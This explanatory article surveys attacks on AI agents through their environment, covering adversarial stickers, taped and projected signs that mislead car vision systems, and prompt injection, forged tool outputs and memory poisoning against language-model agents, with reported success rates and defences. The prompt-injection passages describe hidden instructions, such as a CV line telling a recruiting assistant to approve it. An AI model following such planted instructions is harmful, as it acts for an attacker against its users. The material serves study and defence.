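# Attacks on AI agents through their environment

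## What it means to attack an agent through its environment

An AI agent is a system that takes in observations and acts on them, such as a self-driving car, a warehouse robot, or a software assistant that reads email and books flights. An attacker can make an agent misbehave by changing either its environment or the agent itself. If a car reads road signs, for example, one attacker might alter a sign so that the car's camera accurately records a misleading scene. Another might break into the car's computer and change the software that interprets the picture. Either attack may make the car run a junction, but altering the sign requires no password or contact with the car, and it leaves every component working as designed.

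Altering the sign is an example of *environmental manipulation*, which means changing what an agent perceives in order to change what it does, without altering its software, its trusted instructions or its weights (the learned numbers in a model that determine how it responds). Breaking into the computer is an example of *direct compromise*, which means gaining unauthorised access to the agent's software, hardware, weights, accounts or internal communications. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that it perceives or reads, whether physical or digital, including stop signs and web pages.

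### Where each attacker enters the loop

Agents sense, plan and act in a loop, sensing again after each action because it has usually changed their surroundings. The international safety standard for automated driving functions, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), lists this sense-plan-act model among its principles. In a car, cameras do the sensing, planning software picks a path and a speed, and the steering and brakes carry them out. A software assistant has the same structure but different components. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that makes the plan, a memory that stores facts and past actions, retrieval tools that fetch outside information, and execution tools that change things outside the agent, for example by sending an email or running a command.

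In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Raghavan and Schneier (2025) use the four-step loop that US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised for fighter pilots: observe, orient, decide, act. Orienting means fitting a new observation into an existing picture of the world. They find risks at every step. Stickers and planted text corrupt observation. Poisoned training data corrupts orientation, possibly months before anyone deploys the model. Tampering with a model's later training corrupts its decisions, and hijacked tool calls corrupt its actions.

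Someone who attacks a finished agent by manipulating its environment can only influence it through what it senses. The manipulation has to carry through the agent's perception and planning to produce the action the attacker wants, and it often fails. Researchers therefore usually report the *attack success rate*, which is the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted under stated test conditions. An intruder inside the system can also replace the camera feed, rewrite the plan, or bypass perception by sending a command directly to the brakes.

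Cutting off an agent's inputs isn't a practical defense, because an agent that read nothing from strangers would be of little use. Raghavan and Schneier point out that the competitive advantage of these products, access to information across the whole web, "is identical to the attack surface". They also see a difference between physical and digital observation. Fooling a pilot's radar took stealth or jamming because radar returns obey physics, whereas an attacker can write any claim in text.

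### The attack as a formula

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, give the idea a compact form for agents that rely on software tools. They model the agent as a function A with two inputs and one output:

A(q, e) = r

Here q is the query, meaning the user's question or task. The environment state e consists, in their setting, of what the agent's tools return, such as search results and database records. The response is r. The attacker applies a transformation τ (the Greek letter tau), which turns e into an altered environment τ(e), and the attack works when

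A(q, τ(e)) ≠ A(q, e)

The inequality holds when the same agent, asked the same question, responds differently because its environment was altered. Suppose a user asks a shopping assistant for a reliable kettle. Then q is that request, e is the set of listings and reviews that the search tool returns, and τ adds forged reviews. If the assistant recommends a different kettle than it would have without the forged reviews, the inequality holds.

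A is the same on both sides, which represents the limit on the attacker's access. Zhan and colleagues assume an attacker who can influence what tools return but cannot reach the agent's weights, internal state or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), all of which are part of A. A direct compromise could instead leave e unchanged and replace A with a tampered A′.

Taken literally, the inequality covers more than attacks. A road crew that puts up a real temporary stop sign also changes e, and the car should respond differently. The change is an attack only if the new response is wrong, or at least serves the attacker at the user's expense, and the inequality has no term for that. Zhan and colleagues add one in part of their experiments, where they score answers against a known truth. The inequality also leaves out intent, so fog can satisfy it.

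Zhan and colleagues also assume that an agent cannot consult another source or get at the truth directly, though they grant that it can look for inconsistencies or express doubt. This assumption seems to fit an assistant with a single search tool better than a car with a stored map, where an altered sign changes only one part of e and the rest may contradict it.

### Three ways to mislead an agent

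One way is to disrupt the agent's perception, for example with an *adversarial patch*, a printed pattern designed to make a vision model misread a scene. A vision model turns pixels into scores for the objects it has learned to recognise, and those scores can depend on features that people disregard. A patch that exploits these features can make the wrong object score higher than the right one, while a passer-by sees only a sign with an odd sticker.

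In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in content that a language model reads while working for someone else. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's assistant that scores CVs. A candidate who has no access to the system hides a line in their CV telling the assistant to approve it. The assistant reads the text correctly, but follows the hidden line as if the recruiter had written it.

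False content can mislead an agent that reads it correctly, even if it contains no instructions, because the agent treats it as fact. A filter that looks for commands will not catch it. Zhan and colleagues call this kind of attack "environmental deception" and distinguish it from "instruction hijacking". They also describe what they call a grounding paradox. Developers have agents defer to outside sources so that the agents invent fewer answers, but this deference also makes forged sources effective. Some of the paper's attacks fit the "environmental deception" label only loosely, since fake references that lead an agent in circles waste its effort whether or not it believes their content.

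Both physical and digital environments can be used to give an agent instructions or distort its perception. A robot's camera can pick up printed words that its language model then follows, and a doctored image file can cause an assistant that runs entirely on a server to misperceive what the image shows.

### Why a language model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

The CV trick looks like SQL injection, an older bug that programmers did fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's input so that the database never runs the input as a command.

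David C argues that such a cure can't be built into a language model. The developer's instructions and the outside content reach the model as a single sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from all the text so far. Unlike a database, which processes commands and data differently, a language model has only tokens, and, as Raghavan and Schneier put it, no mechanism exists to mark their privileges.

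Developers try to add a boundary afterwards by training models to prioritize genuine instructions or by marking outside text as data. David C says such marking makes prompt injection harder. But training only makes a model likely to respect the boundary and doesn't guarantee that it will do so for the next document. Raghavan and Schneier object that an attacker can also include the markers or claim priority, and they suspect the problem is unsolvable in today's models. David C is slightly more cautious, expecting that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

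The article prefers the comparison to a *confused deputy*, a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. It describes language models as "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the damage with ordinary code outside the model. For instance, an assistant should have no access to privileged tools while it handles email from strangers.

### What changes when a person supplies the trigger

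Safety engineers already have terms for the accidental version of these attacks. A *functional insufficiency* is a gap in a system's specification, or a limit of its performance, that can cause harm even when nothing is broken. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance in the environment, such as low sun shining into a camera, that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, which relies on cameras alone to see the road. NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 into four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The count had reached nine incidents by March 2026, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which upgraded the inquiry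 to an engineering analysis. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system did not detect the conditions impairing its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The investigation is still open, and in July NHTSA sent Tesla more questions in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

NHTSA does not use ISO's vocabulary, but the case fits it. The trigger is glare, and the insufficiency has two layers. The camera system performs badly in glare, and the monitoring function fails to detect the poor performance.

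*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) traces how a triggering condition can lead to a crash. An object detector misses an object because of bad weather or the object's unusual appearance, and the car then fails to brake. Harm follows only if other conditions also hold, such as a stopped vehicle in the lane, and nobody involved manages to avoid the collision. A momentary miss does little harm because the car can brake harder afterwards, but a miss that lasts throughout the approach may leave no room to avoid a collision.

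When a person causes the error instead of the sun, the chain of events leading up to it is the same. Czarnecki and Kuwajima list unusual appearance as an innocent trigger, and an adversarial patch makes an object look very unusual. Raghavan and Schneier make a similar point about language models, describing the vulnerability as "the feature working correctly".

The difference is how the trigger comes about. Glare and a stopped vehicle coincide by chance, and engineers can try to estimate from driving records how often this happens. An attacker who knows the weakness can choose a place where an error would do harm, supply the trigger again the next day, and look for a different trigger once the maker has fixed the first. Frequencies from ordinary driving are therefore a poor guide to the risk from an attacker. Attackers may not even belong in the same analysis, since ISO excludes "cybersecurity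 threats" from the standard.

### Six categories of "agent trap"

*AI Agent Traps* (March 2026), by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the most detailed attempt to sort attacks on web-reading agents. It groups the attacks by target and compares securing these agents to teaching self-driving cars to reject tampered road signs.

| Category | Target | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
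| Content injection | Perception | Hides instructions in parts of a page or file that software reads and people don't see |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Words or frames source material so that it tilts the agent's conclusions, without giving an open order |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Plants false or misleading material in knowledge bases, stored memory or the examples an agent learns from |
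| Behavioural control | Action | Uses explicit commands to make the agent drop its safeguards, send out private data or start further agents |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | Sends signals that push many similar agents into a collective failure, such as a sudden sell-off |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Uses the agent's output to exploit the biases of the person supervising it |

The categories overlap, as Franklin and colleagues acknowledge. A hidden line of text that makes an assistant leak files counts as both content injection, because of where it is hidden, and behavioural control, because of its effect. The scheme is therefore more useful as a checklist of what needs protecting than as a way of counting attacks.

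The evidence behind the rows is uneven too. Franklin and colleagues describe the systemic and human-in-the-loop categories as more theoretical. Franklin made a stronger claim on X, reported in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, that every type has a documented proof of concept. Both can be true, because a proof of concept is a low standard of evidence, but the paper's wording is safer to rely on. For now, the last two rows are largely forecasts.

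### Where the boundary blurs

Tool outputs are the first awkward case. Zhan and colleagues call their attacker a "Man-in-the-Tool". Such an attacker can publish pages that rank well enough for the search tool to return them, or intercept the tool's reply on its way to the agent, as the researchers' test software does. The agent may receive identical text either way. But publishing a page requires no unauthorised access, while intercepting replies on somebody's live system normally means breaking into a communication channel, which is direct compromise. The same formula and measured success rate can therefore describe attacks that require very different amounts of work.

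Attacks on stored memory are harder to classify. Kim and colleagues group attackers by the access they have during an attack. External attackers reach only outside resources, user-level attackers can also enter prompts, and internal attackers reach the agent's components. They count tool poisoning as external and memory poisoning as internal, assuming that a memory attacker has direct access to the memory. Franklin and colleagues cite a counterexample in which Dong and colleagues (2025) planted malicious records in an agent's memory through crafted interactions, without direct access to it. The agent later retrieves such records alongside its own notes. Raghavan and Schneier see no good solution, since wiping the stored context discards what the agent needs and keeping it preserves the contamination.

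A workable rule is to classify an attack by the access the attacker needed, regardless of where the false material ends up. Planting a web page that an agent then copies into its memory is environmental manipulation, while logging in to the memory store with a stolen password is direct compromise. A hacked news site is still part of the environment of an agent that reads it, because the attacker broke into the site and not the agent's own system.

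The rule does not cover attacks through training data. Raghavan and Schneier describe an attacker who leaves coded text on easily scraped web pages and waits for a developer to train the next model on it. The attacker doesn't break into anything, so this isn't a direct compromise, but training on the text changes the model's weights, so it isn't environmental manipulation either.

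## Stickers and posters on traffic signs, tested on cars on sale

In the best-known attack on a road sign, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in shapes meant to pass for graffiti. They showed pictures of the sign to a *classifier*, a model that gives an image one label from a fixed list, and it labelled the sign as a 45 mph speed limit. They chose signs partly because an attacker with no control over a car's systems can still alter the objects that the car depends on.

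In the laboratory, the team photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away, and the classifier gave the wrong label in all 15. For the drive-by test, they fixed a smartphone to a car, filmed the sign while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. The attack worked in 84.8% of those frames. Similar stickers made a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, read the stop sign as a speed limit of 80 in 80% of the laboratory positions and 87.5% of the drive-by frames. The team counted only images where the classifier read the clean sign correctly under the same conditions, so the classifier's ordinary mistakes do not inflate these rates.

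Some of the successes were narrow, but they count equally toward the success rate. From 5 feet away at an angle of 45 degrees, the first classifier scored the speed limit at 0.37 and the stop sign at 0.31. From 15 feet, straight on, the scores were 0.79 and 0.05.

The test conditions were also very different from those in a working car. Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers and had full access to them. They also cropped each picture by hand, so the classifiers never had to find the sign in a street scene. When they cropped less carefully, the share of images read as the intended speed limit fell to 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other, although both still failed to recognise a stop sign at least 90% of the time. The team thought the attack would probably not work unchanged on existing self-driving cars, according to Fortune's *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could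 Trick Self-Driving Cars* (2017).

### From a classifier to a moving car

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a car electronics company, tested printed signs on one production car at a track in the Negev desert. They altered speed-limit signs because most commercial systems at the time recognised only those. They could see only the final output of the car's classifier, so they designed the signs to fool their own classifiers and relied on *transfer*, the tendency of an image that misleads one model to mislead others.

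About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap, at speeds from 30 to 70 km/h and in changing light. The 40% is a share of signs, not of attempts, and the team printed only a few designs, chosen by screening roughly 1,500. An unscreened design would have been much less likely to work. The team first estimated that fewer than 5% would transfer.

Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a failure when the car ignored the altered sign, because ignoring such a sign is a valid response. They counted it as a success when the recognition system unexpectedly froze for about a minute. Researchers studying how to hide signs would count an ignored sign as a success, so the 40% figure can't be compared directly with rates from their studies.

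Morgulis and colleagues recorded what the car read but not how it drove. The security company McAfee tested both on 2016 Teslas. Its researchers began with computer-generated stickers on a 35 mph sign, then found that a single strip of black tape was enough to make the camera system read 85. One version of Tesla's cruise control let the driver set the speed to the detected limit by double-tapping a lever. When the driver did so, the car started to accelerate towards 85, and the researchers braked well before it reached that speed. Beene (2020) reported the test in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* as a sign of the weaknesses in automated driving.

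Ordinary vandalism could put plain tape on a sign, so the McAfee case is a clear example of a functional insufficiency that either chance or an attacker can trigger. The weakness may have been specific to one generation of camera. A 2020 car with a newer version from the same supplier did not appear susceptible, though McAfee described its testing of that car as very limited.

### Thirty tests on four cars

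Tests on one car on a track and two old Teslas show little about cars in general. By 2024 researchers had published many attacks on sign recognition, but they had tested most of them only on academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2024) tried existing attacks on four car models from some of the best-selling brands in the United States. They presented the work at NDSS, a computer security conference, in 2025.

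Wang and colleagues used stop signs and speed-limit signs. Every attack they tried on the cars aimed to hide a sign so that the car would not register it. One attack came from Eykholt's group, which had adapted its stickers to *detectors*, models that locate and name objects in a scene. Wang's team drove at 5 mph in a rooftop car park and made three runs for each of 30 test combinations.

The attacks never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6%.

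Three failed runs prove little about a single combination, because an attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. But if all 30 combinations had worked half the time, only about four should have failed in every run, and 28 did. Chance can't explain a gap that size. The cars' design doesn't explain all of it either, since academic researchers commonly assume full access to the model they attack, and outsiders rarely have that for a production car.

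Both successful attacks involved stop signs and the same car. The average understates the risk to people who own that car, because at least one attack hid a stop sign from it in every run. An attacker who knows which combination works has no reason to try the other 28.

UC Irvine's announcement (2025) said that sign recognition could be tricked into "seeing nonexistent roadside commands or not seeing actual ones". But the evidence for hiding signs from commercial cars came from one car model, and Wang and colleagues only modelled the faking of signs, without testing it on the cars.

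### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Wang and colleagues traced part of the gap to a feature they call *spatial memorization*. In three of the four cars, the software kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed the sign's position. This is useful in ordinary traffic, where a lorry may block the camera's view of a sign that the car has already detected.

The memory makes real signs harder to hide and false signs easier to introduce. A car's detector gets many chances to find a sign as the car approaches, and a single correct detection puts the sign into memory, so an attack that hides a real sign has to succeed every time. An attack that fakes a sign has to succeed only once, because the memory then keeps the false sign.

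Suppose the detector gets n chances and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. Then

P(hide) = pⁿ

P(fake) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.9 and n = 10, the chance of hiding the sign is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance of faking one is 1 − 0.1¹⁰, which falls short of certainty by one part in ten billion. Weaker and stronger attacks show the same imbalance:

| Chance of success at each moment | Hiding a sign over ten moments | Faking a sign over ten moments |
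|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 0% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 35% | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 90% | almost 100% |

On these assumptions, a pattern that misleads the detector only one time in ten still puts a false sign into the car's memory about two times in three, although it would be a poor attack by the usual measure. To hide a sign nine times out of ten, an attacker needs a pattern that works about 99% of the time at each moment. An attacker who only wants the sign gone could take it down instead.

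Treating the moments as independent is a simplification, because successive frames look much alike. A sticker that works at 20 metres will probably still work at 19. If the moments were perfectly correlated, so that the attack succeeded at all ten or at none, hiding and faking would each succeed 90% of the time. Real cases probably fall between independence and perfect correlation, which would still make faking easier than hiding, but the formula doesn't give the size of the difference.

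The one car that Wang and colleagues fooled has the memory, but the stickers still hid the stop sign in all three runs. If the attack had to succeed at ten independent moments in each run, with a 90% chance at each, it would succeed in all three runs only about 4% of the time. So either the attack was close to perfect against that detector, or its successes at different moments were strongly correlated.

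A car moving at 5 mph collects more frames per metre than one moving at 40 mph, so its system has more chances to detect a real sign and store it in memory. The car-park tests may therefore have made hiding a sign look harder than it would be on a road.

### The same detector in two different cars

Eykholt and colleagues assumed a different design, in which a car classifies every few frames and takes a majority vote before acting. If an attack has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each of ten independent moments, it wins at least six of the ten votes about 99.8% of the time. Against a car with spatial memorization, the same attack hides the sign 35% of the time. The model and its error rate are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the ordinary software that processes the model's outputs.

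A model's error rate is therefore distinct from the system's, and researchers test the two separately. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a study of adversarial patterns on pedestrians' clothing, defines a *model-level* evaluation as one that tests the patch against the object detector and ignores steering and braking. A *system-level* evaluation tests whether the detector's mistake makes the car malfunction. The study's system-level tests took place in a simulator because a physical attack would be expensive and could endanger pedestrians.

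Most of the work on commercial cars falls between these levels. It tests the whole sign-recognition system, including its memory, but measures only what that system reports. A false speed limit on the dashboard means that sign recognition failed, but whether the car also fails depends on what else uses the reading. In McAfee's test, the misread limit affected the car's speed only after the driver accepted it.

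The memory protects against one attack but makes another easier. A car that dropped each sign as soon as the camera lost it would quickly stop responding to a fake, but would also forget a real stop sign when a lorry blocked the view. Missing a stop sign can send a car into crossing traffic, while a false one causes a needless stop, which is dangerous mainly when somebody is close behind. A maker could reasonably prefer the memory for that reason, but the choice depends on how often each error occurs, and an attacker can repeatedly cause the error that the memory makes easier.

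Memory can't explain all 28 blank results, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the only car they fooled had it. Poor transfer is a likely second cause, since a commercial detector differs in unknown ways from the models that academics attack. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports digital tests of an older method for faking stop signs against eight detectors. The method succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was designed for, and less than 5% of the time on most of the others.

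### Fake signs on production cars

Ma and colleagues also tested fake signs on real cars, which the 2024 study had not done. Ningfei Wang is an author of both papers, so the later one is more a continuation than an independent check. The team used an image generator to make pictures that a detector classifies as a traffic sign but most people do not. They drove two production cars from leading brands past the pictures, which were either ahead of the car or off to one side, ten times for each scenario. An observer in the back seat watched the displays for a false 5 km/h limit on one car and a false "Children Crossing" sign on the other. Because of spatial memorization, the team moved the car away and checked that its memory had cleared before each new run.

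The false sign appeared in 97% of runs overall. This fits the prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one, but the cause is unclear because the newer attack also transfers much better. It averaged 82.7% across the eight detectors in the digital tests, against 17.0% for the older method. Separating the effect of the memory from the effect of better transfer would require testing hiding and faking attacks of similar strength on the same cars.

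In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the new method's pictures for a real traffic sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Only 41% thought such a picture was likely to turn up in daily life. Many passers-by would probably find the pictures odd but not mistake them for traffic signs.

Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving in a simulator. The simulated car stopped for the new fake stop sign in all ten runs and never stopped for the older ones. The researchers attributed the difference to detection range. In a separate outdoor comparison, a detector recognised the new picture from as far as 30 metres and the older method's picture from only about 15, which in the simulation left too little time to affect the car's decision. A fake therefore needs to succeed only once, provided the car detects it early enough to act on it.

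Attempts to filter out such pictures faced a trade-off between stopping the attack and detecting genuine signs. One filter, which looks for image regions that differ from normal scenes, left the attack with a 44% success rate, but the model then detected only 4% of genuine signs. A gentler filter preserved 97% of genuine detections but let the attack succeed 83% of the time.

### From the display to the brakes

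*Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025), a field study of ordinary driving with no attacks, describes a Tesla feature that slows the car when it detects a stop sign and stops it at a line drawn on the touchscreen. McAfee's 2020 statement that modern cars did not rely on stop signs to apply the brakes is therefore out of date. On a car with such a feature, a false detection could have physical consequences beyond a wrong icon on the dashboard. The 97% result doesn't show whether this would happen, because Ma and colleagues tested different functions and recorded only what the displays showed.

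Other parts of a car may also correct a mistaken detection. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on the sensors of autonomous vehicles, notes that tracking software tolerates occasional misses, so an attacker who wants to hide an object has to make the software miss it repeatedly. This is similar to how remembering a sign helps, but it applies to objects in general. Many vehicles also combine several sensors, and one may detect an object that another misses. Yet of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review, researchers had evaluated only 4 against a system that combines sensors. Combining sensors may help less with signs, because lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can detect a flat panel more easily than it can read it.

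Robotaxis have more of this redundancy than most private cars, but the public evidence about them is informal. In 2024 Jason Carr, who makes videos in Arizona, stood near the edge of a road in a T-shirt printed with a stop sign, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards lists the episode as *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024). According to CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks*, some viewers objected that the cars had stopped for a pedestrian and not for his shirt, and Carr tried again from the footpath.

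The taxis drove on when he hid the shirt, as well as when he walked away, which counts against the objection. But a man covering his shirt may also move or turn, so a proper test would compare the printed shirt with a plain one, worn in the same spot over many passes. No such controlled test of a sign attack on a robotaxi appears to be public. The shirt also differs from an adversarial patch because a person can see the stop sign on it, but knows that a stop sign on somebody's chest does not govern the road.

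## Projected images and road markings, and how carmakers replied

If Carr's shirt did stop the taxis, their mistake was to treat a picture of a sign as a sign that applied to them. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel had already provoked this mistake in cars with driver assistance, using projectors and a television screen. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, in *Phantom of the ADAS*, call such an image a *phantom*, meaning a picture without depth that a car's system takes for a real object. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance system.)

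The researchers tested two commercial products. The Mobileye 630 PRO is a windscreen camera with a small display, which warns the driver but can't steer or brake. Tesla's Autopilot, tested on a Model X, can steer and brake.

### Phantoms on the road and on a screen

The Mobileye tests came first. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) fitted the device to a Renault Captur and drove it through a town while a drone-mounted projector displayed a false speed-limit sign. The device showed a limit of 90 km/h on a road where the limit was 30. The team also made slower runs past a projection screen, 20 for every hour of the day. False signs could fool the device at any hour, but did so most often in the evening and at night. It accepted signs in the wrong colours but rejected all seven wrong shapes the team tried, which showed that it checked a sign's outline but not whether a physical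 sign was there.

In the Tesla test, a person held the projector because local rules kept drones away from roads. The team projected a human figure onto a closed road while the car approached at 18 mph on cruise control. The car's display showed a pedestrian, and the car braked to 14 mph. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* describes another test, in which Autopilot followed projected lane lines into the oncoming lane.

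Later in 2020 the team edited a stop sign into half a second of an advertisement and played the ad on a 42-inch television, which stood in for a digital billboard on a closed campus road. A Model X with newer hardware stopped in the middle of the road. The researchers did not break into a real billboard. An attacker who did would still be manipulating only the car's environment, just as someone who hacks a news site manipulates the environment of an assistant that reads it.

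These driving tests were demonstrations on empty roads, so they give little idea of how often a phantom would work in traffic. The team measured detection separately, with a screen two metres in front of the car. The Tesla detected every phantom stop sign that was shown for half a second or more, but a car may detect a sign without braking for it.

### Stickers that a Tesla followed as a lane

A year earlier, Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, had misled a Tesla with marks on the ground. Its report, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), describes tests on a Model S running 2018 software. The team first tried to stop the car from detecting a real lane line. That worked only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them, and the team concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust. They suspected that Tesla had trained it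 on many broken and partly covered lines.

They then tried to create a false lane instead, reasoning that a system able to recognise a lane from damaged paint might also recognise one from only a few marks. They put small stickers on the ground at an intersection and switched on Autosteer, Tesla's lane-keeping function. The car treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane and drove into the oncoming lane.

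Faking road markings was easier than hiding them, as it was with traffic signs. Here the weakness seems to come from the car's tolerance for worn paint, which is useful on most roads, and probably not from its memory.

Keen did not say how many times it ran the intersection test, which used one car and one layout. The team had also broken into the car's computer to study its software. The stickers work without that access, but the weakness might have been harder to find without it.

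### What the makers said

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies alongside its findings. Tesla called the lane result "not a real-world concern", saying that a driver could override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to. In the same project, the team had also taken over the steering by directly compromising the Autopilot computer. Tesla called the main weakness behind this attack a "vulnerability" and said it had already fixed it with security updates in 2017 and 2018.

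The company also ruled the report ineligible for its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. That decision covered the whole report, including the break-in, so it doesn't show how Tesla classed the stickers. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, publicly called the research "solid work", the South China Morning Post reported.

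Mobileye's reply about phantoms is public only through the researchers, who told Threatpost that the company had found "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest". According to this account, the device detected an image of a street sign and correctly accepted it.

Mobileye made the cameras in the Teslas that McAfee tested with a taped speed-limit sign. A Mobileye spokesperson said that the altered sign could fool people too and that the system was there to support human drivers, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*. The company told Gizmodo that because the sign could also fool people, it did not consider the stickers an adversarial attack. Tesla acknowledged McAfee's findings but said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating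 by 50 miles per hour*.

Tesla gave the researchers two different answers about phantom images. It first declined to comment because the team had changed the car's internal configuration to turn on an experimental stop-sign feature for some tests. That was a fair objection to those tests, which the team left out of its first paper. But the researchers said the change did not affect the braking for the pedestrian or the swerve into the oncoming lane. Tesla gave its second answer in October 2020, after it had released a stop-sign feature to owners. It wrote that Autopilot was only for "a fully attentive driver" with hands on the wheel, according to the WIRED article in Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*.

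### A vulnerability, a limitation or no defect

The two sides agree on more than these exchanges suggest. Nassi and colleagues themselves write that phantoms are "definitely not bugs", because there is no faulty code to patch. An object detector matches shapes, edges and colours, and its training pictures included no projections labelled as fakes, so it treats a phantom as a real object. The researchers call this a fundamental flaw in the models, which is close to what safety engineers mean by a functional insufficiency. But Nassi and colleagues dispute Mobileye's view that there is nothing to fix.

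Carmakers can argue that a driver-assistance system also depends on the driver. In the researchers' film of the false lane lines, the owner braked and took control. *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article listed under Ben-Gurion University, called this "exactly what should happen". Carmakers also have a good safety reason to trust the camera, because a car that ignored every obstacle its other sensors had missed would sometimes hit a real one. Ben Nassi, who led the phantom research, concedes that such a policy would probably cause some accidents. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) wrote that nobody had yet encountered attacks of this kind in the wild.

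Mobileye's point about human drivers is somewhat convincing for a taped sign, which a driver new to the road might briefly misread. It is much less convincing for phantoms. Ars Technica thought most of the projected images would not have fooled a typical driver. A driver may never notice a sign that appears for half a second in an advertisement.

The researchers' main concern is that neither product checked whether the object was real. The Model X braked for a projected figure even though it had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. They suspect that Tesla deliberately follows a "better safe than sorry" policy. They also doubt that drivers supervise the systems as carmakers assume. In a 2019 survey cited by Ars Technica, nearly half of the drivers thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on, and 6% thought it was fine to nap.

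An attentive driver can guard against some of these errors better than others. A false reading from the Mobileye device has no effect unless the driver acts on it. A drift towards the wrong lane may leave the driver a second or two to grab the wheel. Sudden braking leaves almost no time to react, and the Tesla driver's attention does not protect the car behind.

FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* cites experts who said the Keen lane test fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. Software companies can define that scope differently for their own products. Microsoft, for example, treated EchoLeak, in which an email misled its Copilot assistant, as a vulnerability.

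### The same mistake without an attacker

In April 2021 a Tesla owner named Andy Weedman posted that his Model 3 kept "slamming on the brakes" on a stretch of road with no stop sign. After a few drives he noticed a billboard that reminded motorists to stop for school buses and included a picture of a stop sign, according to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*. His video shows the car braking from 35 mph to a full stop, according to Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign*.

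This closely resembles the Ben-Gurion billboard test, except that the advertisement was printed and nobody meant any harm. Levin describes similar clips from other owners in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon*. In one, a car on a 40 mph road began to slow for a Burger King sign before carrying on, and in another, a car misidentified a low yellow moon as a traffic light. Owners' videos can't show how common such errors are, but Weedman's car made the mistake repeatedly at the same place, so a passing glitch is unlikely.

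Carmakers warn customers about errors of this kind. Kia lists a sign attached to another vehicle among the conditions in its *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, and a Honda manual on ManualsLib mentions lorries with speed-limit stickers on the back. In *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, Tesla tells drivers never to predict where the feature will stop or continue. These makers treat signs that don't govern the road as a known limitation and leave the driver to catch the error, so anyone who causes such an error deliberately is using a weakness that the maker has already published.

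### Checking whether a sign is real

Tesla could presumably train its cars to ignore signs on billboards. Jalopnik pointed out that this is risky because a real stop sign may stand in front of a billboard, and the two can look like one object to the camera.

The Ben-Gurion team proposed a more selective check, which they named GhostBusters. It examines each sign that the detector finds, using four small neural networks that look at different evidence:

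- The context network sees the surroundings with the sign masked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network looks for textures such as brick or leaves showing through.
- The light network looks for unusual brightness, since a projection gives off more light than painted metal.
- The depth network uses the way the scene shifts between video frames as the car moves.

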